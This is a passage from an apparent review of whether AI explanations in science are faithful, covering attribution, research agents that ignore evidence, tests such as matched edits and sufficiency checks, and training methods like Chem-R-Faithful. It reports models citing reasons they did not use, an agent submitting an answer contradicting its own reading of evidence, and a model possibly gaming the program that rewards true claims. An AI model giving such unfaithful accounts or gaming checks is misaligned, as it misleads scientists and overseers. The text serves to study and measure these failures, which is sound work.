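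Wrongly rejected candidates are a more serious problem, because no experiment reveals the mistake. Suppose a model labels a compound toxic because of the salt it comes with, but the explanation attributes the prediction to a nitro group. A chemist who believes the explanation might drop every compound in the series that has a nitro group. Nobody would then make those compounds and discover that some were safe.

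The knot theorem also depended on a choice of this kind, since the mathematicians used the attribution to choose which measurements to work with. Duede replies that they could have found the same three by testing which combination of measurements best predicted the signature. That is true for a short list of measurements, but a biologist with 20,000 genes can't test every combination, so a misleading attribution could determine what the laboratory studies for years.

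### Sullivan on understanding

Scientists also want to understand why a result holds. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) accepts that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but argues that understanding is a separate aim of science. If an AI system understood something that no human did, the scientific community would still have a gap in its understanding.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, concludes that an opaque model can provide understanding of a phenomenon. The main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

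In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coin sit on a board. A coin moves to an empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, although no coin required most of its neighbours to be like itself. The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Whether they did segregate a particular city is a how-actually question. Answering it requires evidence about why people there moved, which closer study of the model's code would not provide.

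Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon | What it can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma from photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| Predicts diseases from medical records | Partial, because it may track doctors' decisions to order tests | How records could predict disease, but not why a patient becomes ill |
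| Predicts sexual orientation from dating photographs | Very weak, because it partly tracks grooming and styles of photograph | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

The third network picked the gay man from a pair of men 91% of the time when it had five photographs of each. Its developers presented this accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But the accuracy could come from differences in grooming, which have nothing to do with these hormones, so it is poor evidence for the theory. Sullivan argues that because the networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why one provides more understanding than another.

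Sullivan's argument still requires some knowledge of what each network relies on. The objection to the third network, for example, depends on knowing that it responds to grooming. Sullivan suggests that saliency maps, which are attributions for images, can reveal such problems well enough, and later work by Sullivan again stresses the higher-level features that a model relies on. An unfaithful map could conceal those features. If it highlighted the jawline when the network was using the haircut, researchers might collect good evidence about jaws and hormones that had nothing to do with the network's success. Understanding therefore requires an explanation that is faithful about the main features, though not about every internal calculation.

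Some philosophers doubt the comparison with Schelling's model. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without representing the mechanism behind it. If this is right, a faithful explanation of a network might reveal only which patterns it uses, and scientists would have to find the mechanism some other way.

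### Illusions of understanding

A correct result can make a false explanation more convincing. If a model proposes a molecule and gives a reason for it, and the molecule works, the chemist may take the success as evidence for the reason too. But Chem-R often gave correct answers alongside invented chemistry. Without the explanation, the chemist would at least know that the reason was unknown.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools can exploit people's cognitive limitations and leave scientists believing they understand more about the world than they do. Scientists may also believe they have explored more possibilities, or been more objective, than they have. For example, if a chemistry model always explains toxicity by naming chemical groups, researchers might test one group after another and think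 they had covered every likely cause, without ever considering how the body breaks the compound down.

Messeri and Crockett fear a period in which science will "produce more but understand less", as a few methods and questions crowd out the rest. They base this on a reading of about 100 papers, books and other works, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. Their reading makes the risk credible, but it can't show how often scientists have illusions of understanding, or whether unfaithful explanations cause more of them than faithful ones.

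Even before AI tools existed, people commonly thought they could explain how a toilet works until someone asked them to. Shiffrin and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe this effect and suggest that answers from search engines and AI could strengthen it, because people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up. They also mention that people can believe a source has given a deep explanation when it has given a shallow one, an impression that an invented mechanism could easily create.

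Some researchers who write with AI already try to guard against this. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) is a largely AI-written paper about a method for training neural networks. Its human authors warn of "closure failure", in which a text makes a question sound settled before anyone has verified the claims. They inspected the theorems and experimental records themselves, and told the AI system to weaken or remove claims that were not fully supported.

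### Do research agents use their evidence?

Research agents are language models that run experiments through software tools. They both choose the tests and explain the results, so poor reasoning can affect a whole investigation. Ríos-García and colleagues studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Four domains mostly involved following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. One involved planning how to synthesise a molecule. In the other three, agents had to form and test hypotheses to identify the ions in a solution, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infer a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

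The researchers studied the agents' reasoning in about 620 runs in which the agents wrote down their thoughts between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and linked related steps. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgement or hypothesis. The table shows the share of traces in which each pattern appeared at least once. The figures for individual models are averages across the tasks.

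| Pattern in the trace | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a piece of evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after evidence against it | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested a hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

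The exact rates are uncertain because an appendix gives conflicting figures for some of these patterns. In that appendix, the rate of revision after contrary evidence is only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. All three models are also well behind the best ones available now.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". This is compatible with Duede's view, since an independent experiment could still justify an agent's answer. The conclusion matters for answers that nobody checks, but for those answers, the rate at which agents ignore evidence supports it less than it seems to.

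Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files, and a single unused output put a whole trace in the 68% that ignored evidence. Longer runs therefore had more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful model and tended to make the most tool calls, but it also had the highest rate of ignored evidence. The rate was higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in those that required hypotheses (60%), although agents did better on the procedural tasks. By this measure, ignoring evidence doesn't reliably predict a wrong answer.

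The labelling may also have inflated the rate. Claude labelled the traces under instructions to omit any link it was unsure about, and each omitted link could make evidence look ignored. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have judged only the steps and links Claude had marked, so their agreement would not show how many it had missed. In some long runs, the agent may have lost the evidence, because the software cut older tool outputs to 100 characters when the model's context window filled up.

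Even perfect labels would describe only the text, not the computation. Hint tests have shown that models can use information without mentioning it, so an agent may act on a result that it never discusses. A model can also say it is using evidence and then fail to use it properly. In the study's main example of ignored evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved 20 possible structures with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, including the right one. It wrote that it was looking back at the list, then simulated the spectrum of a compound with only 16 carbon atoms, which can't have been on the list.

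A model's actions and answers are better evidence than the links in its reasoning trace. In another run, the same model proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted that compound as its final answer. Whatever happened inside the model, its answer contradicted evidence that the model had interpreted correctly.

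The best support for the researchers' conclusion comes from repeated trials, which require no labels. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

probability of k successes in a row = pᵏ

On the ion and spectroscopy tasks, this probability fell below 5% within four to six attempts, roughly what we would expect from an agent that succeeds half the time. We can't justify trusting an unchecked answer from a process that unreliable, even if its reasoning looks sound. But where agents carried out a procedure dependably, their track record could justify relying on them even if they left some evidence unused.

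The researchers also tested whether an agent's record affects what it does next by starting new runs with steps from earlier runs. In the ion and spectroscopy tasks, starting with the late steps of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less. Agents evidently depend on the record, but these steps included tool outputs as well as reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stated reasons caused the drop.

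### When faithfulness carries weight

Faithfulness matters most when checking a result is slow or expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. If a drug candidate fails in mice, the target may have been wrong, or the dose too low. A research team's explanation of why the drug should have worked will influence which possibility it investigates next, so a false explanation can survive the experiment and misdirect the next one.

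The consequences of being wrong matter as well. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for stronger evidence linking a model to the world and for more transparency about the model. A chemist screening thousands of cheap compounds can tolerate an explanation that would not justify starting a clinical trial.

Faithfulness also matters when scientists use a model outside the conditions they tested it in. A track record supports a new prediction only if the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the model's performance. The melanoma network was trained mainly on photographs of white skin and was unreliable on other skin tones. If a faithful explanation had shown that the network relied on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, doctors would have had a specific reason to expect this problem.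 An explanation that mentioned only the mole's irregular edge would have falsely reassured them.

A result is hard to extend without knowing the reason for it. In Anthropic's protein design work, Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins that bound to TNFα, an important target for anti-inflammatory drugs. Claude Mythos Preview had the higher success rate overall but failed on that target, and Anthropic isn't sure why. A researcher can see from the laboratory results which proteins bound, but not which model to choose for the next difficult target.

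Finally, faithfulness is essential when the explanation is itself the finding. Duede accepts that opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a result in its own right. Suppose a paper reports that a protein model identified an enzyme's active site by itself, citing a highlighted residue as evidence. The paper makes one claim about the enzyme and another about the model. Biologists can test the claim about the enzyme by changing the residue and measuring whether the reaction stops. But the reaction could stop even if the model had ignored that residue, so testing the claim about the model requires an experiment on the model.

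## How can faithfulness be tested in a particular science?

A laboratory can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing what the explanation cites and checking whether the prediction changes. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change more than it does after a similar edit to something the explanation doesn't mention. The laboratory should also compare the explanation with one written by someone who has never seen the model, because anyone who knows some chemistry will often name a chemical group that the model happened to use.

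These experiments need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on commercial models. But the results are easy to misread, and published measures of faithfulness often disagree. A laboratory should therefore run several tests and decide beforehand what each outcome would mean.

### Check each claim against the data

Suppose a model predicts that a compound will dissolve well in water because "it is small and has a hydroxyl group, which bonds with water". This explanation contains two claims about the molecule, one about chemistry, and one that these features led the model to its prediction. Software can check the claims about the molecule, and a textbook can settle the chemistry, but testing the claim about the model requires an experiment on the model.

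A model's claims are easier to separate if it writes in a format that distinguishes different kinds of claim. *MolLean* has separate kinds of statement for building a molecule, altering it and observing something about it, each with its own form of evidence. Most models write ordinary prose, so someone has to extract the claims, preferably without knowing the results of the later experiments.

A chemist shouldn't rely on a false claim about the molecule, but the model may still have used it. For example, the model might have miscounted the hydroxyl groups and based its prediction on the wrong number. A true claim is grounded, but it may have had no influence on the prediction.

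This kind of check is easily mistaken for a test of faithfulness. In *PertReason*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked language models how a drug or a genetic change would affect the activity of a particular gene, and which chain of genes would carry the effect. They counted a chain as correct if it ran unbroken from the cause to the affected gene and included at least half the links in a reference chain built from databases. They call this "mechanistic faithfulness", but it measures agreement with the reference, so a model that guessed the answer and then recalled a standard pathway would pass.

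### Change the cited feature and a matched one

The next step is to replace the hydroxyl group with a hydrogen atom and run the model again. Almost any edit will change the prediction a little, so the laboratory also needs a matched edit of similar size to a part that the explanation doesn't mention, such as replacing a methyl group with a hydrogen. The useful figure is the difference:

effect of the cited group = average change after editing it − average change after the matched edits

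A clearly positive difference shows that the prediction depended on the hydroxyl group or on something that changed with it, such as the molecule's weight. Trying several replacements, such as fluorine as well as hydrogen, helps separate these possibilities. If there is no difference, the explanation probably cited the wrong thing, unless another part of the molecule gave the model the same information. The laboratory can check for that by editing both parts together, as with the two halogens in the attribution example.

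Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, show how to score features that a model cites and features that it doesn't:

necessity = share of runs in which the output changes when only that feature changes

sufficiency = share of runs in which the output stays the same when only that feature remains

One study tested five models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort, on 100 invented client profiles. Each profile had 18 details, such as age and financial goals. The models had to choose a financial adviser for each client and name the three details that had most influenced the choice. In 57.6% of responses, at least one uncited detail had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited one. The same was true of sufficiency scores in 58.1% of responses.

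These figures probably overstate the problem. They compare the highest of 15 uncited scores with the lowest of three cited ones, and each score is based on only three runs, so an uncited detail will sometimes score higher by chance. A laboratory can avoid this by choosing its matched feature before seeing any results.

Another experiment by Pawar and colleagues shows why the matched edit is necessary. Models rated how risky a prompt was and ranked the passages that had influenced the rating. When the researchers replaced a passage with another that posed the same kind of risk, the rating still changed about 31% of the time, almost regardless of whether the model had ranked the passage first, second or third. Without a control, someone might have taken that 31% as evidence that the cited passages mattered.

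### A worked example and the blind baseline

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory tests a solubility model on 200 molecules, each with one hydroxyl group. It decides beforehand to count the group as influencing a prediction if replacing the group changes the predicted solubility at least threefold and the matched edit does not. By this standard, the group influenced 80 predictions. The model's explanations cite the group for 120 molecules, including 60 of the 80 whose predictions it influenced.

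| | Explanation cites the group | Explanation doesn't cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group influenced the prediction | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Group did not influence it | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

precision = 60 ÷ 120 = 50%

recall = 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

Precision is the share of citations that name a real influence on the model, and recall is the share of real influences that the explanations cite. All 120 citations are grounded, because every molecule has a hydroxyl group, but half are unfaithful.

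A writer who has never seen the model could cite the hydroxyl group every time. This writer's precision would be 80 ÷ 200 = 40%, and the recall would be 100%. The model's recall is lower, at 75%, and its precision is only 10 points higher. Without this blind baseline, nobody could tell how much of either of the model's scores came from information about the model and how much from the fact that hydroxyl groups often affect solubility.

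A better single figure subtracts the mistaken citations:

discrimination = share of influenced predictions with a citation − share of other predictions with a citation

The model scores 75% − 50% = 25 points, and the blind writer scores 100% − 100% = 0. A writer who cited the hydroxyl group for 120 molecules at random would be right about 48 of them on average. The model was right about 60, which is about 3.5 standard deviations higher, so its explanations contain some information about how it works. But when one of its explanations cites the group, there is still only an even chance that the group mattered.

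A stronger baseline would be explanations written by a chemist, or another language model, who sees each molecule and the prediction but knows nothing else about the model. That writer might cite the group mainly in small molecules, where it should matter most, and be right 58 times out of 120. The model's own explanations would then add almost nothing to what someone could guess from general chemical knowledge.

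Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this stronger kind of baseline. In their test, a second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. It does this with and without the first model's explanation:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

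If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20%. For the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain information about it that an outsider can't supply.

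The questions were simple choices about topics like heart disease and staff turnover, so the result may not extend to molecules. About 5–15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

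### Conflicts, traces and internal states

Many models receive notes with the molecule, such as its name or data on similar compounds. In an evidence conflict, the laboratory pairs the structure of a soluble compound with the notes for an insoluble one, and vice versa. It should use only compounds whose solubility the model predicts correctly when the structure and notes agree. If the answers follow the notes, an explanation that credits the hydroxyl group is wrong about what decided those answers, though the model may still use the structure when nothing contradicts it. If the answers follow the structure, the notes didn't decide them, but the test doesn't show which atoms did. Fang and colleagues' results for BioReason show how one-sided the outcome can be.

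If the model writes a reasoning trace, the laboratory can put a false statement in it and let the model continue. It should compare the effect with that of harmless rewording, as Li and colleagues did with synonyms. A false statement that changes the answer more often than rewording does must have had some influence. If it has no more effect than rewording, the model may have ignored the statement, or it may have noticed the error and gone back to the question. This test can also miss effects too small to change the answer. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues instead measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when they corrupt a single step, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

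Causal mediation analysis, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies to hints, separates influences that pass through the trace from those that bypass it. In the solubility example, the laboratory could remove the hydroxyl group from the question but keep the trace the model wrote for the original molecule. If the prediction stays the same, the group's influence probably passed through the trace. If the prediction changes as much as it would with a new trace, the model took the information directly from the question.

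With access to the weights, the laboratory can alter the model's internal values for the hydroxyl group and then restore them, as Lu and colleagues did for catalytic residues in RumiFold. If the prediction changes and then returns to the original, the model uses information stored in those values. If the prediction doesn't change, the same information may be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the values for neighbouring atoms. The laboratory can also make edits of the same size to the values for other atoms, to check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

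*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues) tests faithfulness by erasing the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights. If the prediction then changes, it probably depended on what the step stated. A laboratory using this method would still have to check that the model answers unrelated questions as before, because erasing one fact can damage others.

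### Adapting the tests to a field

The edits have to suit the data. In chemistry, for instance, researchers can often compare two real molecules that differ at only one site, known as a matched molecular pair, rather than invent a molecule.

| Field | Edit to what the explanation cites | Matched control | Likely complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Matched molecular pair that differs at the cited group | Pair that differs at an uncited site | The edit also changes weight or charge |
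| Proteins | Point mutation at the cited residue | Similar mutation at an equally buried residue | The model still recognises the protein's family |
| Genomics | Change to one DNA base in the cited site | Same change at a nearby uncited base | The edit creates a new signal by accident |
| Single-cell data | Removal of the cited genes from the cell's data | Removal of other genes with similar activity | Related genes give the same information |
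| Physics | New value for a constant in the cited equation | New units, with the numbers converted to match | The model recalls the usual answer |

In physics, the equation a model cites predicts exactly how its answer should change when the inputs change. If a model explains the time a ball takes to fall with t = √(2h/g), a 20-metre drop should take about 2 seconds on Earth, where g is 9.8 m/s², and 5 seconds on the Moon, where g is 1.6 m/s². If the model still answers 2 seconds for the Moon, it isn't using the equation properly. Restating the height as 2,000 centimetres should not change the answer.

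For proteins, biologists can also use mutation scans, which measure how nearly every single-residue change affects a real protein. These scans test whether a model's predictions are right, not whether its explanations are faithful. Suppose a model's explanation is that it relied on residue 57. If changing that residue changes the model's prediction but the scan shows no effect on the real protein, the explanation is faithful but wrong about the protein. If the scan shows a large effect but the prediction stays the same, the residue matters in the real protein, but the model probably didn't rely on it.

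Researchers can also easily pick examples in which the method worked. *Position* (2026), a paper on models of genomes, criticises the common practice of showing one to five successful explanations. It recommends choosing the measure of success before looking at any explanations, reporting results for every test case, and comparing those results with the effect of masking random parts of the input.

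### Comparing causes with stated reasons

Explanations usually give several reasons, and some will have mattered more than others. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure whether a model mentions the most influential ones most often. A language model first lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. Every concept gets two scores:

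causal effect = average of KL(answers to the rewritten question ‖ answers to the original)

stated effect = share of explanations that give the concept as a reason

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across concepts. It is 1 if explanations mention concepts in proportion to their influence.

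In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other person, now the woman, 70% of the time. By the formula above, gender had an effect of about 0.42. None of the model's explanations mentioned gender, so its stated effect was zero.

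They also tested three models, all long since replaced by newer ones, on 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty was large (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5), so the order of the models may be due to chance.

The individual concepts are more informative. One question was about the long-term management of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food.

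| Concept in the question | Causal effect on Claude's answers | Share of Claude's explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A table like this would be more useful to a laboratory than the overall score, because it shows which reasons the explanations leave out. For a solubility model, the concepts could be chemical groups, and matched molecular pairs could replace the rewritten questions.

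Such a replacement would avoid some of the method's weaknesses. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the model rewriting the questions makes mistakes, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a question mentions both a fever and an infection, removing one may barely change the answer because the other implies it. Mayne and colleagues tried the method on breast cancer data and found that it produced medically inconsistent patients. In their own test, they instead used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic and allows features to interact, but makes it harder to tell which feature changed the answer.

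### Does the explanation contain enough information?

An explanation can cite only real influences and still leave out most of what determined the answer. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) tests whether a free-text explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the model's output. Earlier tests of sufficiency, such as the nitro-group example, worked only on explanations that pick out particular features. This test works on any text, and the researcher doesn't have to guess what the explanation might have omitted.

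The model first gives an answer and an explanation. It then sees only the explanation and invents other inputs that could have led to it. Finally, it answers those inputs. The explanation is sufficient if the answers match:

p(y | x) = average of p(y | x′) over the inputs x′ that fit the explanation

Suppose a model explains that a compound dissolves well in water because it has a hydroxyl group. When asked for other compounds that fit this explanation, the model might suggest ethanol, glycerol and cholesterol. Cholesterol has a hydroxyl group but hardly dissolves in water. If the model correctly predicts this low solubility, its explanation must have left something out, such as the size of the rest of the molecule.

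According to a theorem in the paper, this kind of sufficiency also depends on the collection of inputs, unless every possible input that fits the explanation leads to the same output. A laboratory therefore has to say which compounds its result applies to.

Nguyen and colleagues let the model invent the inputs, which should favour it, since it can choose cases that suit its explanation. They still found that explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy, so we can't assume that a better model explains itself more completely. The test can miss relevant cases, because a model might never think of cholesterol. A laboratory could reduce this problem by also testing the explanation on compounds from its own collection.

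### Do the tests work on models with known reasons?

A test of faithfulness can be wrong. The best way to check it is to run it on a model already known to use a particular rule, as the planted-rule benchmarks do for attribution methods.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for written explanations. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they made one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital and another treat London as the capital, mostly by supplying the false fact in the prompt. Both versions should answer no, but for different reasons, so "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to only one of them. A good measure should give it a higher score for that version's answer than the explanation about London:

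diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher

Zaman and Srivastava tried seven measures on four tasks with two small models, and none was significantly better than chance (a score of 0.5) on every task with both models. For instance, replacing the trace with dots scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model but 0.28 with the other. Paraphrasing the trace was the most dependable measure, scoring above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, though the difference from chance was significant in only five.

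Some of the low scores have other causes. Measures that give only a yes or no often rated both explanations the same, and a tie counted as a failure. In one case, using changes in probability instead raised the score for cutting a trace short from 0.03 to 0.75. On one task, the false facts often seemed not to have taken effect, so the supposedly faithful explanation may not have been faithful. Still, the results are a good reason not to trust a measure just because it is widely used.

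Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, used a simple model that classifies handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution is its brightness times a fixed weight, so the true explanation is known exactly. They changed the weights so that one corner pixel contributed more than any other, but by the same amount for every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was still faithful, but a popular score that checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object fell from 100% to zero. A test that rewards agreement with textbook chemistry can also give a faithful explanation a low score.

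A controlled experiment with small language models gives more encouraging results. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes training such models on a simple artificial task with varying amounts of error in the example reasoning. The study measured unfaithfulness by testing whether the written steps were consistent with each other and whether changing them changed the answer. Unfaithfulness was low on both measures until the errors passed a certain level, then rose sharply.

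A laboratory could check its tests by training a copy of its solubility model to rely on a chosen feature, such as fluorine. If the tests can't detect that known influence, finding no influence in the original model means little. Researchers call a model with a deliberately installed trait a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism must show the trait reliably and remain about as capable as the original. If training damaged the copy, the tests might work on it only because of that damage. Several of the earlier studies the paper reviews checked for the trait but not for general ability.

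### When the results disagree

Some disagreement is random, because language models can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that even removing a comma can change the output. The laboratory should therefore also run the unaltered question several times. If the answer varies in 8% of repeats, an edit that changes 10% of answers provides almost no evidence that the edited content affected them.

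Many answers can change while accuracy stays the same, as in the test with BioReason's shuffled DNA. A laboratory should therefore record how many answers changed, how many became right and how many became wrong.

Cutting a trace short can leave half a sentence, which the model would rarely see otherwise. Zaman and Srivastava note that a fall in the answer's probability may then reflect the strange text rather than the missing reasoning. This is another reason to replace statements rather than cut them.

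Even careful measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) scores several measures by how well they agree with annotators' labels for individual traces, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On a set of logic questions, the measure that inserts mistakes into the trace scored between 6 and 30, depending on the model. The measure that cuts the trace short scored between −15 and 13, and was the best one for Gemini 2.5 Flash but among the worst for a small Llama model. The labels are also judgements, so poor agreement with them doesn't prove that a measure is at fault.

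*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares six measures of faithfulness and finds that improving a model's score on a measure that alters the text doesn't always improve its scores on the others. Small choices within a single test can also change the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) uses three methods to detect whether a model acknowledges a hint, and concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that one number can capture.

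Faithfulness tests measure objective facts about a model, such as whether replacing a hydroxyl group changes its prediction or whether a false sentence in the trace changes its answer. Averaging the results would hide the differences between these facts. A solubility model might do well when the laboratory edits the groups it cites but fail the sufficiency test. Its explanations could then help a chemist choose which group to alter in a particular compound, but not anticipate the model's prediction for the next compound.

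## Can training make scientific explanations more faithful?

Training can make a model's explanations more accurate, and some methods make its answers depend more on the reasoning it writes. But there is little evidence that training has made scientific models' stated reasons more faithful. After training, one chemistry model invented far fewer chemical groups, but changing the groups it named affected its answers even less than before. Systems that compute the answer from the explanation offer stronger guarantees of faithfulness, though they still don't explain why the model chose its steps.

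### Why rewarding answers is not enough

Reinforcement learning in chemistry often rewards only the answer. For example, *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) describes a reward that depends on the prompt and the proposed molecule. The model gets this reward if the molecule meets a condition, such as a drug-likeness score of at least 0.9, and otherwise gets nothing.

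Li and colleagues write the average reward in this kind of training as

J(π) = E[r(A, y)]

Here π is the model, A is its answer, y is the correct answer, and r is the reward for answering A when y is correct. E is the average over the questions x and the traces T and answers A that the model generates for them. The trace T does not appear inside the brackets, so a model with made-up reasoning in its traces gets the same average reward as a model with faithful traces if both give the same answers.

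This argument applies only when a model can reach the answer without the false claim. If inventing a group made wrong answers more likely, rewarding correct answers would indirectly discourage it. But changing the groups that Chem-R named rarely changed its answers, so this pressure was probably weak.

Chem-R's training results fit this account. The general-purpose model it started from fabricated 34.7% of its claims about chemical groups. Training it to imitate written chemical reasoning reduced this to 22.1%, and a further stage that rewarded answers left it at 22.6%.

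Rewarding answers doesn't reliably make a model use its reasoning, either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small general model on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers. They cut each trace after k tokens and measured pₖ, the probability that the model would then give its original answer:

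reliance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the length of the full trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are the same. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote anything. During training, reliance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18.

On some tasks, the final traces neither influenced the answer much nor contained enough information for another model to work it out. On these tasks, training the model to answer without reasoning gave accuracy about 5 percentage points higher.

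### Rewarding true claims

Li and colleagues continued Chem-R's training with a reward that also depended on the trace. They called the new model Chem-R-Faithful. Its reward was

r = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer × C + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination ÷ 100) + 0.2 × grounded

C is 1 if their checking program finds no fabricated group in the trace and 0 if it finds one. A correct answer therefore earns no accuracy reward when the reasoning contains an invented group. The hallucination score also covers contradictions in the trace and errors in the answer. The last term rewards the model for naming real groups:

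grounded = 2 × [min(v, 5) ÷ 5] × [v ÷ (v + f)]

Here v is the number of verified groups and f the number of fabricated ones. Without this term, a model could avoid fabrication by naming no groups and would face no penalty for doing so.

Suppose the model correctly turns a caption into a molecule, but its trace names three real groups and one invented one. Leaving out the invented group would have raised its score by 0.40 for accuracy, 0.06 for grounding and about 0.02 for avoiding hallucination.

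After training on 80,000 examples, a chemistry model fabricated 4.3% of its claims, down from 22.6%, with no measurable loss in task performance. Depending on the kind of task, 84% to 91% of its traces contained no detected fabrication.

The true improvement may be smaller, because the same program supplied the reward and scored the result. The model may have learned to phrase some false claims in ways the program doesn't recognise. Li and colleagues also trained only one such model, and compared it with the released Chem-R rather than with a copy given the same amount of extra training on answers alone.

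### True claims that the model may not use

Chem-R-Faithful's reward depends on whether the model's claims are true, not on whether the model used them to reach its answer. On caption-to-molecule questions, the program accepts any group that appears in the molecule the model proposes. The model can therefore write its full answer early and then list the groups in it, in which case the list would describe the answer accurately but would not be the reason for it.

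Li and colleagues found a possible sign of this shortcut, as the complete answer appeared in 22% of Chem-R-Faithful's traces, compared with 14% of Chem-R's. To find out what the new model used, they repeated their earlier experiment, altering traces that contained a drafted structure and had led to correct answers.

| What the researchers replaced in the trace | Chem-R answers that became wrong | Chem-R-Faithful answers that became wrong |
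|---|---|---|
| Names of chemical groups | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Drafted structure | 11.4% | 31.9% |
| Drafted structure, where the trace never contained the whole answer | 11.5% | 34.6% |

Chem-R-Faithful depended much more than before on the structures it drafted, even when they were only part of the answer. But altering the groups it named changed its answers less than before. By this test, its notes became more useful and its statements about groups more accurate, but those statements did not become a more faithful account of how it reached its answers.

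A more favourable explanation for the 1.8% is that training, which penalised false groups, may have made the model better at ignoring one that the researchers inserted, while still using the true ones. Removing true groups without adding false ones would help test this. The two models' figures also come from different sets of answers, because the researchers tested each model on questions it had answered correctly.

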